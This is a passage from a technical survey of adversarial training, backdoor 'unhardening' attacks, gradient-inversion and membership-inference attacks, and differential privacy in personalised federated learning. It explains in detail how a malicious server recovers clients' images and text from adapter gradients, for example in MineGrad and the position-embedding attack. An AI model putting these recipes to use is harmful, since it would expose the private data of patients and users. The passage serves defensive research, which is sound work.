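SFAT gives more weight to the clients with the lowest loss on adversarial examples, typically 1.2 times the weight of the others. On CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly among clients, this raised robust accuracy from 32.6% to 37.1% and ordinary accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4%. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.5 points under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, and by 1.4 points under PGD in a separate test with 50 clients.

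SFAT adds almost no overhead, since each client sends only one extra number. But it reduces the influence on the shared model of clients with the highest losses, which probably include those with unusual data. The server also relies on the losses that clients report, so a malicious client could report a falsely low loss to increase its influence.

### When only some clients can afford it

Many phones cannot do eleven times the usual computation. In *FADE*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested what happens if only 20 of 100 clients train adversarially and the rest train as usual. They ran the test with one shared model and, separately, with FedBN, in which clients keep their normalisation layers private.

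| Robust accuracy | All clients harden | 20% of clients harden |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one shared model | 33.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FedBN | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one shared model | 66.9% | 48.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedBN | 82.9% | 16.0% |

The shared and personalised models had different test sets, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. The drop was much larger with personalisation. A likely reason is that the private normalisation layers of the other 80 clients had processed only clean images. Accuracy on clean images rose in every case, by 10 points for the shared model on CIFAR-10, so a client that tested only on clean images would see an improvement.

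FedRBN is a low-compute way to restore robustness that copies normalisation statistics from hardened clients to the rest. It brought FedBN's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 53.1%. However, in the FedProphet tests, which used one shared model and larger networks, FedRBN reached 42.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on Caltech-256. Under AutoAttack, the Caltech-256 figure fell to zero.

pFedDef asks clients with spare capacity to do more instead. It raises their share of adversarial examples until each of the underlying distributions has roughly the intended share overall, so a weak client benefits from stronger clients with similar data. This helped most when few clients had computing power to spare. It cannot help a weak client whose data resemble nobody else's.

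### Training one piece of the model at a time

FADE lets weak devices take part in hardening. It cuts the network into modules of neighbouring layers and adds a small layer to each module to predict the label from the module's output. A client can then train one module without loading the layers after it. In each round, the client picks a module at random, runs its data through the earlier layers, and searches for harmful changes to the module's input rather than to the original image. Stronger devices can train larger modules or the whole network. The server averages each layer over the clients that trained it.

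A network of robust modules may not itself be robust, because one module may turn a small change into a large one. Tang and colleagues prove that the whole network is robust if each module can withstand the largest change the previous one may pass on. The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex in each module's output.

In FedProphet, clients train the model's modules in order, from input to output, and freeze each one before starting the next. The server tracks the ratio of ordinary to robust accuracy and adjusts the strength of the perturbations to keep that ratio steady. On Caltech-256, this adjustment raised robust accuracy from 10.8% to 19.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%.

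The next table compares FADE and FedProphet with adversarial training of the whole network. The FADE figures are for FedBN on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients training the whole network and the others training one module at a time. The FedProphet figures are for one shared model.

| | Memory saved | Computation or time | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE, 2 modules | Over 40% | 50% less computation | 81.7% → 81.1% | 57.3% → 59.1% |
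| FADE, 4 modules | Over 70% | 75% less computation | 81.7% → 78.7% | 57.3% → 57.4% |
| FedProphet, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 2.4 times as fast | 79.7% → 77.8% | 56.8% → 59.2% |
| FedProphet, Caltech-256 | 80% | 10.8 times as fast | 46.6% → 45.0% | 19.8% → 19.7% |
| FedProphet, Caltech-256, more weak devices | 80% | 7.7 times as fast | 46.6% → 43.4% | 19.8% → 14.9% |

Both methods keep most of the robustness, but their reductions in computation, memory and time have limits. A 75% reduction from eleven times the ordinary computation still leaves a client doing nearly three times the ordinary amount per round, to train only a quarter of the network. FADE's memory figures include only the parameters a device loads, not the intermediate results it must also store. Tang and colleagues compared FedProphet's speed with that of devices that had too little memory for the whole network and had to keep moving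 parts of it to and from storage. A hospital with enough memory would gain much less speed.

The last row shows that the method works less well when more of the devices are weak. Fewer devices could then train several modules together, and robust accuracy on Caltech-256 fell by a quarter.

### Adapters and language models

Clients with large pretrained models can harden an adapter instead of all the weights. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a variant of LoRA that freezes the pretrained weights and one of the adapter's two matrices, and trains only the other matrix. They first tested this variant on CIFAR-10 without federated learning.

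| | Large vision transformer, all weights | Same, adapter | ResNet-18, all weights | Same, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 292 million | 1.15 million | 11.2 million | 0.26 million |
| Memory | 11.4 GB | 3.3 GB | 1.25 GB | 0.49 GB |
| Time per pass over the data | 6,380 s | 4,390 s | 380 s | 300 s |
| Ordinary accuracy | 70.7% | 75.9% | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 62.2% | 63.0% | 54.4% | 46.7% |

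For the large model, the adapter cut memory use by 71% with no loss of accuracy. Time fell by only 31%, because the inner search still passes through the whole network at every step. The much smaller ResNet-18 lost almost eight points of robust accuracy, so the method does not suit every model.

In the federated version, clients share the adapter and keep the final classifier private. In tests with three vision transformers, this gave higher ordinary and robust accuracy than sharing both. Each client then fine-tunes a few layers on clean images to regain ordinary accuracy, choosing those that should affect robustness least. Qi and colleagues also consider an attacker who never took part in training but downloads the public pretrained model. Such an attacker has most of the weights of any client that uses adapters on that model.

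Another option is to train only the prompt that accompanies each input. *FedAPT* (2025) does this for models that combine images and text. It reports higher accuracy than five other methods on both unmodified and manipulated inputs across 11 datasets, using 1 to 16 training images per class.

Text raises a further problem, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. Finding the worst replacement means trying many words, which is slow for a large language model. *FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead alters the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model converts each piece of text into. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on images. The server combines the updates with the geometric median.

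Pang and colleagues tested the models on benchmark texts with misleading changes. One change adds the words "and false is not true" to a positive film review, which the model should still recognise as positive. The table shows how often such changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over four tasks.

| | Plain federated averaging | FedEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 17.6% | 14.4% |
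| Phi-3-mini | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 16.6% |

Only Zephyr-7B improved noticeably, and it lost about two points of ordinary accuracy. The geometric median alone lowered its rate to 16.9%, and the altered embeddings alone to 16.4%. Mistral-7B became slightly easier to mislead, though its ordinary accuracy rose by almost eight points. A fourth model, Gemma, answered "yes" to every question in three of the tasks, so its results mean little.

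Pang and colleagues used the same perturbation strength for every model and suggest that this may explain the uneven results. They don't report training time or memory use, but training with K steps should again take about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Changes outside the trained set

The min-max objective covers only the changes in S. If S allows small changes to every pixel, the training offers no assurance against a bright sticker on part of the image, a rotation, or the same kind of change at twice the strength. A client could train on several kinds of change, but each needs its own search. S is harder to define for text, because a small change to an embedding may not correspond to any real sentence, and a harmless rewording may move the embedding a long way.

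Even within S, the best CIFAR-10 models in the FADE and FedProphet tests misclassified about 40% of altered images. Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Without SFAT, the federated model tested by Zhu and colleagues was 40.1% accurate under a single-step attack, 32.6% under 20 steps of PGD and 29.2% under AutoAttack.

Bad-PFL's faint backdoor trigger stays within the limit of 8 used to train FedProphet, so a hardened model might resist it unless malicious clients remove the hardening.

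### Clients who undo the hardening

Malicious clients can remove the robustness that hardening adds. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied attackers who push the shared model back towards one that never had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, a single attacker who already had such a model reduced robust accuracy from 42.7% to 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, because the attack also removed the accuracy loss caused by hardening.

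The trimmed mean and the median stopped attackers who tried this in a single round, but attackers who spread the change over many rounds got past the trimmed mean. The table gives robust accuracy after 20 rounds of attack. The mixed rule uses the median in the five layers where hardened and ordinary models differ most, and the trimmed mean in the other 16.

| Attackers, of 40 | Share trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Mixed rule |
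|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 12.1% | 23.7% |

If all 40 clients take part in each round, the rule drops two, four or eight values at each end. Every row of the table has more attackers than that, so the results show what happens when the server underestimates the number of malicious clients. They do not show that a correctly set trimmed mean would fail.

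Median aggregation lost only a little robustness as long as fewer than half of the clients were malicious. It does worse when few clients can run adversarial training, even if nobody attacks. Kim and colleagues compared a system in which all 40 clients generated adversarial examples with one in which 15 clients generated about the same total. Robust accuracy in the second system was 20% lower with the median and 14% lower with the trimmed mean.

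All these tests used one shared model. pFedDef may be harder to protect, because its clients send several component models and, according to its own paper, standard robust aggregation does not necessarily work with it. However, a loss of hardening is easier to notice than a backdoor, because a client can run PGD on some of its own images after each round and compare the result with the previous round's. Twenty PGD steps on 100 images take about as much computation as ordinary training on 2,000 images.

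## What can be inferred from the part of the model that a client shares?

A server can learn about clients' data without tampering with the model, because every update is computed from that data. Sometimes this takes no more than a division. Take a linear layer, z = Wx + b, and a client that sends the gradient for a single example x. Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's i-th output. By the chain rule,

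∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = gᵢ,

so dividing the first by the second gives xⱼ. If x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and g₁ = −0.4, the server receives −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by −0.4 returns x exactly. If this is the network's first layer, x is the client's data.

If the batch contains a second example, the same calculation can return a blend of the two. Suppose the second example is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), with a derivative of −0.1 at the same output. The gradients of the two examples are averaged, and the ratio becomes (0.32, 0.74, 0.5), which is 80% the first example and 20% the second. The server can still recover one example exactly if the other does not activate that neuron, because the other's derivative is then zero.

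### Searching for inputs that fit

Most image models do not start with a linear layer of this kind, so attackers usually search for the input instead. They start from random noise x, compute the gradient it would produce at the current parameters w, and change x step by step to minimise

D(∇ℓ(w; x), gradient received) + λR(x).

D measures the distance between the two gradients, and R penalises images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too much. The attacker also needs the labels, and can often work them out from the gradient of the last layer.

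Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested how well this works. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At a PSNR of 20, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full range, and at 26 it is a twentieth. Even a plain grey image scores about 12 on CIFAR-10, because colour values in that dataset typically differ from their mean by a quarter of the range.

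With an untrained ResNet-18, the attack reached 22.0 on a single CIFAR-10 image but only 12.6 on a batch of 32, hardly better than a grey image. A larger batch means more unknown pixels to fit to the same number of gradient values. Guo and colleagues prove that the limit on the error grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch, but they assume that the function the attack minimises has a single lowest point, which is rarely true of neural networks.

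Images with the same label are also harder to separate, because their gradients are similar. In batches of four, PSNR fell from 20.0 when two images shared a label to 14.0 when all four did. This may partly protect clients who hold only one or two classes, although the server then learns which classes those are. Trained models leak less than untrained ones for the same reason, so clients are most exposed in the early rounds.

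Federated averaging adds another obstacle, because the server sees only the total change from many local steps, not the parameters at which the client computed each gradient. The attacker therefore has to simulate the client's training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PSNR was between 11.5 and 15.2 when the attacker knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and below 12 when the attacker treated the update as a single gradient. The same attack had reached 21.4 on one image and one step.

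A malicious server can recover individual images even from large batches. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a linear layer at the start of the network whose neurons all measure the same property, such as brightness, but with different thresholds. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same images, except those whose brightness lies between the thresholds. If there is only one such image, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only that image's contribution, and dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients gives every pixel. With 1,000 neurons, Guo and colleagues exactly recovered 60 of the 64 CIFAR-10 images in a batch. However, a client that checks the model's architecture would find the extra layer.

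### Does sharing less protect?

Keeping the head private, as FedRep does, hides from an attacker the usual source of labels and a part of the network needed to compute gradients. But the client still sends the layers closest to the raw data.

Adapters seem more promising, since clients share so little. With a LoRA adapter, a layer computes W₀x + BAx. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for one input are

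∂ℓ/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂ℓ/∂A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ.

B normally starts at zero, so at first the gradient for A is also zero and the gradient for B reveals x only through Ax. With rank 8 and a width of 4,096, Ax contains 8 numbers, compared with 4,096 in x. But once B is no longer zero, every row of A's gradient is a multiple of x, which reveals x except for its scale.

A text contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), and each row mixes all of them. An attack called DAGER can still find the tokens by testing which vocabulary entries fit the mixtures, but only if the number of tokens does not exceed the adapter's rank. Ranks are typically between 1 and 64, so longer texts seemed safe.

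Two attacks weaken this case. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) assumes a malicious server. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) assumes a server that follows the protocol but chooses the model's design. The table compares both attacks with the adapter tests by Guo and colleagues. The image results are for CIFAR-10.

| | Guo and colleagues | Badiya and colleagues | Sami and colleagues |
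|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Curious | Curious, but adds parameters to the model | Malicious, replaces pretrained weights and adapters |
| Other knowledge | Labels | Labels, and a generator trained on similar images | None needed |
| Rank | Not stated | 128 | 4 |
| One example | PSNR 14.0 | PSNR 25.9 | Text almost perfect |
| Larger batches | PSNR 12.1 with 64 images | PSNR 21.0 with 4 images, 11.8 with 32 | 98–99.8% of tokens with 8 texts, 42–52% with 64 |

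Guo and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and processes them like words, by matching only the adapter's gradients. They concluded that attackers can breach privacy for small images but not for large ones. Even for small images, the PSNR was 14, only slightly better than a plain grey image would score. The structural similarity was 0.52, where 1 means identical, so the attack recovered some shapes but got the colours wrong.

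### Adding parameters that leak positions

Badiya and colleagues found that vision transformers are hard to attack partly because an image with its patches jumbled can produce nearly the same gradient as the original. The model distinguishes patches by position embeddings, lists of numbers that it adds to each patch, which are normally frozen during adapter training. In the attack, the server specifies a model with trainable position embeddings in every layer and uses their gradients to work out where each patch belongs.

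The attack also searches only among images that a pretrained generator can produce, and adjusts the generator towards the end. The generator and the position gradients both matter. An attack with the generator but no position gradients reached a PSNR of 15.8, and two attacks with position gradients but no generator reached 12.0 and 16.6.

The result also holds for larger images, where the earlier attack had failed. On faces at 128 × 128 pixels, the extra parameters raised PSNR from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels, enough to recognise individuals. Lowering the rank to 16 gave little protection, as the extra parameters still raised PSNR by more than 10 decibels. The figures in the table are for adapters whose matrices both start at random values. When B started at zero, as is usual, PSNR was 23.5 instead of 25.9.

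Clients would have little reason to suspect the model. It was 97.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% for the standard design, and 85.0% accurate on a dataset of cars, compared with 84.4%. Clients could probably defend themselves by insisting on the standard design, which would lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points on these datasets.

Large batches and several local steps still protected the images well, with PSNR between 13.1 and 13.6 when clients held 16 images. The high PSNR values therefore apply to a client that sends the gradient of one or a few images, which clients normally don't do in federated averaging.

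### How MineGrad reads text from an adapter

In MineGrad, the server sets the model's weights so that it can recover the client's words from the adapter's gradient. It gives every position in the text its own marker by adding 100 to one coordinate of the token's embedding and subtracting 100 from another. It sets the frozen layers to pass the embeddings through unchanged. In the adapter, it sets the matrix B to zero and sets each row of the matrix A to pick out one marker. The gradient for each column of B is then a weighted sum of all the embeddings, with far more weight on one position than on the others. The server rescales the column, subtracts the marker and looks up the word.

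Each column reveals one token, so a rank-4 adapter reveals four. To recover more tokens, the attack assigns different positions in the text to different layers. Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token texts using four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. The attack can use every layer but the last, so one rank-4 adapter per layer would reveal up to 44 tokens. Reducing the rank is therefore a weak defence, and recovery with rank 2 and several layers was as good as with rank 16 and one layer.

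With several texts in a batch, each column contains an average of the words at one position, and the server searches the vocabulary for words that could produce it. This explains why about half of the tokens stayed hidden with 64 texts. The attack also works on images, but Sami and colleagues use a different quality measure for those, so the results are hard to compare with results given in PSNR.

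The poisoned model assigns nearly all probability to one class whatever the input, so a client that tested it on a few labelled examples before training would notice that it was useless. Sami and colleagues respond that phones train in the background with nobody watching, and that the attack needs only one round. This is plausible for phones, but a hospital could easily run this check and refuse to send an update if the model failed.

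### Who can tell that a record was used?

Membership inference reveals less than reconstruction, but what it reveals can be just as sensitive. If a model was trained on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on than on other records. This gap grows when a model overfits, which is more likely with little training data. A personalised model fits a smaller set of data more closely, so it is likely to leak more about that set.

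How much this matters depends on who can see the model. Ditto's personalised models and the private layers of FedRep and FedBN stay with the client, so the server can attack only what it receives. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the server still sees each client's updates and all earlier versions of the model, so it can follow how the loss on a record changes over the rounds. It can also compare clients' local models and attribute a record to the client whose model fits it best, which is probably easier when clients' data differ. Other clients can follow the shared model over time in the same way.

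A personalised model is a privacy risk if outsiders can query it. A hospital that offers predictions from its personalised model exposes a model fitted to its own patients, whereas predictions from the shared model would reflect the patients of all participating hospitals.

Clustering exposes models more widely. In the iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA), the server keeps several models and sends all of them to the clients. Each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data, trains it and sends it back. Clients outside a small group can therefore inspect the model that group trained.

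Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, tested a membership inference attack on 200 clients in two groups, whose handwritten digits were rotated by different angles. They trained imitation models on similar data, then used those models' outputs to train a classifier to recognise whether a record was in a model's training data. When the minority made up 10% of clients, the attack was right 81% of the time on the minority's model and 51.5% on the majority's, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the minority's model fell to 63% when the minority made up 30% of clients, and accuracy was 52% when the groups were equal in size.

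Their mitigation, IFCA-MIR, changes how clients choose a group. The server attacks each model itself and publishes the attack's accuracy. Client i then chooses the model with the lowest value of

αᵢ × loss + βᵢ × attack accuracy,

where αᵢ and βᵢ add up to 1 and express how much the client cares about each. The table shows averages before and after the change.

| IFCA → IFCA-MIR | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
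|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, minority model | 76.1% → 79.1% | 72.2% → 73.3% | 78.5% → 79.2% |
| Attack accuracy, majority model | 52.1% → 53.0% | 53.7% → 52.5% | 60.4% → 59.5% |
| Model accuracy | 81.6% → 79.7% | 72.7% → 70.4% | 72.5% → 71.9% |

The method hardly made the models safer, and the minority's model became slightly easier to attack. Fewer clients had a model that could be attacked more accurately than they were willing to tolerate, but this was because cautious minority clients moved to the majority's model. The remaining minority clients had a model trained on even less data. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly reduce the risk, and that too many moves could make the minority model unusable.

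Moving to the majority group may also protect a minority client less than the table suggests, because the majority's figure is an average over all its records. The client's records are unusual in that group, so the model may memorise them more than most. The client also has to trust the server, which needs similar data of its own to run the attacks. Clients could run the attacks themselves, but this would take extra computation.

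### Cheap defences without a guarantee

Some defences add little overhead or even reduce traffic. With gradient compression, a client sends only the largest values of its update. In a test described by Bai and colleagues, two clients trained a model to classify the sentiment of texts, and sending 10% of the values lowered the attack's AUC from 0.93 to 0.84. (AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The attack lost only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, probably because the largest values carry most of the information.

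Pruning removes parameters from the model. Pruned models with fewer than 5% of the original parameters have matched the original's accuracy and been less vulnerable to membership inference. But pruned models may need retraining to regain accuracy, and training on the same records again can make a model memorise them.

A client can also reveal less by sending only the sign of each gradient value, as in signSGD. Each sign takes one bit instead of the 16 or 32 needed for the full value. Bai and colleagues cite work in which this countered membership inference and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy may fall much further in personalised training, since a rule that used only signs made models far less accurate in the Bad-PFL backdoor tests.

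All of this evidence comes from running existing attacks, so it shows only that those attacks fail. In 2025, Guo and colleagues advised clients to use complex networks, large batches and several local steps, and to check the model they receive, and wrote that users could then stop worrying about current attacks. The advice on batches and local steps has held up, but their finding that large images are safe with adapters did not hold against an attacker who could add position parameters. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every possible attack, including future ones.

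*A New Federated Learning Framework Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyperFL, a more elaborate substitution that passes the usual tests but still has an obvious weak point. Each client has a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters θ of another network. The client keeps the final classifier and the hypernetwork's input, a short list of numbers, private. It sends only the hypernetwork's parameters, so the server never receives θ or its gradient. For large pretrained models, the hypernetwork generates only the adapters. The paper reports that HyperFL resists gradient inversion with accuracy comparable to federated averaging.

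Suppose, though, that the hypernetwork ends in an ordinary linear layer, θ = Hu + c, where u is the output of the previous layer. The gradient for c is identical to the gradient for θ, which HyperFL is meant to hide. Dividing the gradient for H by the gradient for c gives u, just as it gave x at the start of this section, and the server can calculate θ from u. The server would still lack the private classifier, and several local steps would make the result less accurate, but clients can have both protections without a hypernetwork.

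## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost, and does personalisation lower the price?

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomised training, one with a person's data and one without. The training M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in this way and any set E of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The small number δ, often 10⁻⁵, allows for rare failures. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether someone's data were used in training can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure. That limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

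Known attacks often succeed much less than the differential privacy guarantee allows. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested membership inference on four clients that trained with ε = 8.6. The attack's accuracy fell from 75% to 55%, where random guessing would achieve 50%, even though the guarantee at that ε rules out almost nothing. A large ε can therefore help against current attacks, but it gives little assurance about future ones.

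"A person's data" can mean one record or everything a user holds. Record-level protection suits a hospital hiding each patient, while user-level protection suits a phone that holds years of one person's messages. A record-level guarantee weakens as a user contributes more records, so ε = 0.1 per record amounts to ε = 10 for a user with 100 records. In another test by Naseri and colleagues, record-level noise did not stop an attacker from inferring a property shared by many of a client's records.

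### Clipping and noise

For user-level protection, the server first clips the updates, which means that it shortens any update longer than C to length C. No client can then change the sum by more than C. The server adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of clients:

(1/n) · [Σ uᵢ · min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²)].

The noise term is a separate random number for each parameter, with standard deviation σC. A smaller ε requires a larger σ. This takes little computation and does not change the message size. For record-level protection, each client instead clips the gradient of each example and adds noise during its own training.

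If clients trust the server, it can add noise with standard deviation σC once to the sum of the updates, which leaves σC/n in the average. Otherwise, each client has to add that much noise to its own update before sending it. The n independent noises combine to √n·σC in the sum and σC/√n in the average, which is √n times as much as with a trusted server. With 10,000 clients, the noise is 100 times as large, and it would take 100 million clients to match the precision a trusted server gets from 10,000.

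Secure aggregation avoids most of this loss of accuracy. Since the server can see only the sum of the clients' updates, each client can add a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to the noise a trusted server would have added.

The number of parameters also matters, because noise in d parameters has a length of about σC√d, while the sum of n clipped updates has a length of at most nC. The table gives the ratio of noise to signal in one round with σ = 1, for the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight language model and its 4.19 million adapter parameters. These ratios are best cases because they assume that all updates have length C and point the same way.

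| Noise divided by signal | 1,000 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, server adds noise | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| All weights, server adds noise | 84 | 8.4 |
| Adapters, each client adds noise | 65 | 20 |
| All weights, each client adds noise | 2,600 | 840 |

Training can still work with a ratio above 1, because the noise from different rounds partly cancels out while useful updates build up. But each round also reveals some information about the data, which adds to the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of all rounds are added together, so 300 rounds use 300 times the budget of one. With more careful accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Running 100 times as many rounds for the same total ε then requires about ten times as much noise in each round.

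### Why private parameters help

A parameter that never leaves the client needs no noise, but this alone reduces the noise only slightly when few parameters stay private. If a client keeps a tenth of its parameters private, the length of the noise vector falls by only about 5%, because it is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters shared.

Clipping probably matters more. Suppose nine clients send an update of −1 and an unusual client sends 9. The average is zero, so the shared model is already at its best compromise. If the server clips each update at 1, the average becomes (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8, and the model moves further from what the unusual client needs. Clipping at 9 would avoid this but require nine times as much noise.

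*Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that private heads ease this conflict. When clients classify the same features differently, their gradients for a single shared model stay large even at the best compromise. If each client has its own head and the same features suit all of them, their gradients for the shared layers shrink towards zero, so clipping them to a small C distorts them less.

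This line of work guarantees joint differential privacy. The server publishes noisy messages that everyone can read, and each client combines them with its own data to make a personalised model. Even if all but one of the clients pool their data and models, they learn little about the remaining one. This requires either a trusted server or secure aggregation, because noise is added only after the updates leave the clients.

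It also requires client i to keep its personalised model to itself, because the client fitted that model to its own data without noise. If a hospital publishes its model or lets outsiders query it, the other hospitals remain protected, because the model depends on their data only through the noisy messages. To protect its own patients, the hospital would also have to add noise to its private training, and it has only its own records to average that noise over.

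### When learning alone is cheaper

A client that learns alone needs no noise, so learning alone is the natural baseline. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) calculates when it performs better than collaborating. Each client uses parameters w + θᵢ, where w is shared and θᵢ is private. In each round, a client takes a step on θᵢ and sends a clipped gradient for w, to which the server adds noise. α sets how fast w is updated compared with θᵢ, and α = 0 means learning alone.

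They assume a smooth, convex loss and gradients of length at most G. If all clients happen to need the same parameters v, the main terms of the error bound, leaving out constants, are

- learning alone: ‖v‖ · s/√m
- learning only w: ‖v‖ · [s/√(nm) + G·√(d·log(1/δ))/(nε)],

where m is the number of examples per client and s is the standard deviation of the gradients. The last term is the cost of privacy, and it does not shrink as clients collect more data. Learning alone therefore has the better bound once m exceeds roughly

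n²s²ε² / (d·G²·log(1/δ)).

With s = G, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is about 870 examples for 1,000 clients and 87,000 for 10,000. This calculation assumes that all clients need the same model, so noise alone can outweigh the benefit of collaboration. The threshold should be lower when clients' needs differ.

Bietti and colleagues predicted tags for questions from 500 Stack Overflow users. The best α was moderate without noise and small with it. Personalisation helped less on 1,000 people's handwritten digits, where each client had only about 100 training images and gained more from sharing. On both datasets, choosing α separately for each noise level gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than using only shared or only private parameters.

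A fairness problem arises when clients hold different amounts of data. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the largest client determines how much noise the server must add. Giving every client equal weight avoids this but uses the data less efficiently.

### Sharing only the representation

CENTAUR, the method of Shen and colleagues, adds user-level privacy to FedRep. The server clips clients' updates to the shared layers and adds noise. The table gives accuracy at ε = 1. "Noisy averaging" means federated averaging with noise, after which each client fine-tunes its head without noise.

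| Dataset, clients, classes per client | Learning alone | Noisy averaging | Bietti and colleagues | CENTAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500, 5 | 50.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000, 2 | 74.1% | 57.0% | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000, 5 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 44.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000, 5 | 39.2% | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.5% |
| EMNIST, 1,000, 5 | 93.5% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
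| EMNIST, 2,000, 5 | 90.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 92.8% |

Noisy averaging was always less accurate than learning alone, by up to 17 points, so privacy reduced its accuracy by more than collaboration raised it. CENTAUR was the only method that clearly beat learning alone in every comparison, even on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, though by no more than 5.3 points. The networks were small, and each client had only 50 to 100 images and so had much to gain from collaborating.

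For linear models, Shen and colleagues prove that the error in the shared projection is of order d/(nε), where d is the number of input features. The best earlier result was d^1.5/(nε), which is ten times larger for 100 features. The proof assumes that labels contain no noise and that the clients' features are uncorrelated.

Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, allow noisy labels and let the distribution of features vary between clients, though the features must still be uncorrelated. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how varied the clients are, the excess error with a projection from d features to k numbers is at most

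d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m.

The terms are the error added by privacy, the error from learning the projection with limited data, and the error from fitting the private weights. The privacy term is about dk times smaller than in Priv-AltMin, an earlier method by Jain and colleagues. With 20,000 clients, d = 50, k = 2, m = 10 and ε = 1, the terms are 0.00001, 0.0003 and 0.2. Almost all the error then comes from fitting each client's private weights to only a few examples, and privacy adds very little. With 200 clients, the privacy term would be 0.125.

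The method also needs a rough first guess of the projection, which it must compute privately. The error of that guess is of order d^1.5/(nε), so the guess is useful only with well over d^1.5/ε clients. Ignoring constants, that is about 350 clients for 50 features and 260,000 for 4,096 features. For classification, Snedeker and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on d, but their procedure is impractical because it must choose among exponentially many candidate projections.

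### Clients at the edge

In *Privacy-Utility-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Personalized Federated Learning for Edge Computing*, Teraiya and Shukla (2026) study the same split for sensors and other small devices. Each device keeps its head, clips its update to the shared layers and adds noise before sending it. On FEMNIST, they report higher average accuracy and smaller differences between clients than the other federated methods they tested. They focus particularly on the 10% of clients with the lowest accuracy, because clipping and noise can hurt these clients most.

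They look for operating points, settings where a client cannot improve privacy, accuracy or traffic without making another worse. Stronger privacy does not increase traffic per round, since adding noise does not change the size of an update. Instead, the client loses accuracy or needs extra rounds, which increase total traffic and use up more of the privacy budget.

To find these points, Teraiya and Shukla track how many clients exceed the clipping limit and how long the updates are. These statistics come from private data, so a server that published them would need to add noise to them too. Teraiya and Shukla's calculation of ε also counts the random choice of clients in each round as added privacy, but the server knows which clients it chose. The resulting ε therefore applies to outsiders but not to the server, which they list as a possible attacker.

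### Private adapters

Adapters reduce d far more than private heads do. *DP-DyLoRA* (Xu, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of fine-tuning transformers for speech, images and text under user-level privacy. Fine-tuning all weights generally caused a huge loss of accuracy. LoRA did best among the existing methods that train only a few parameters.

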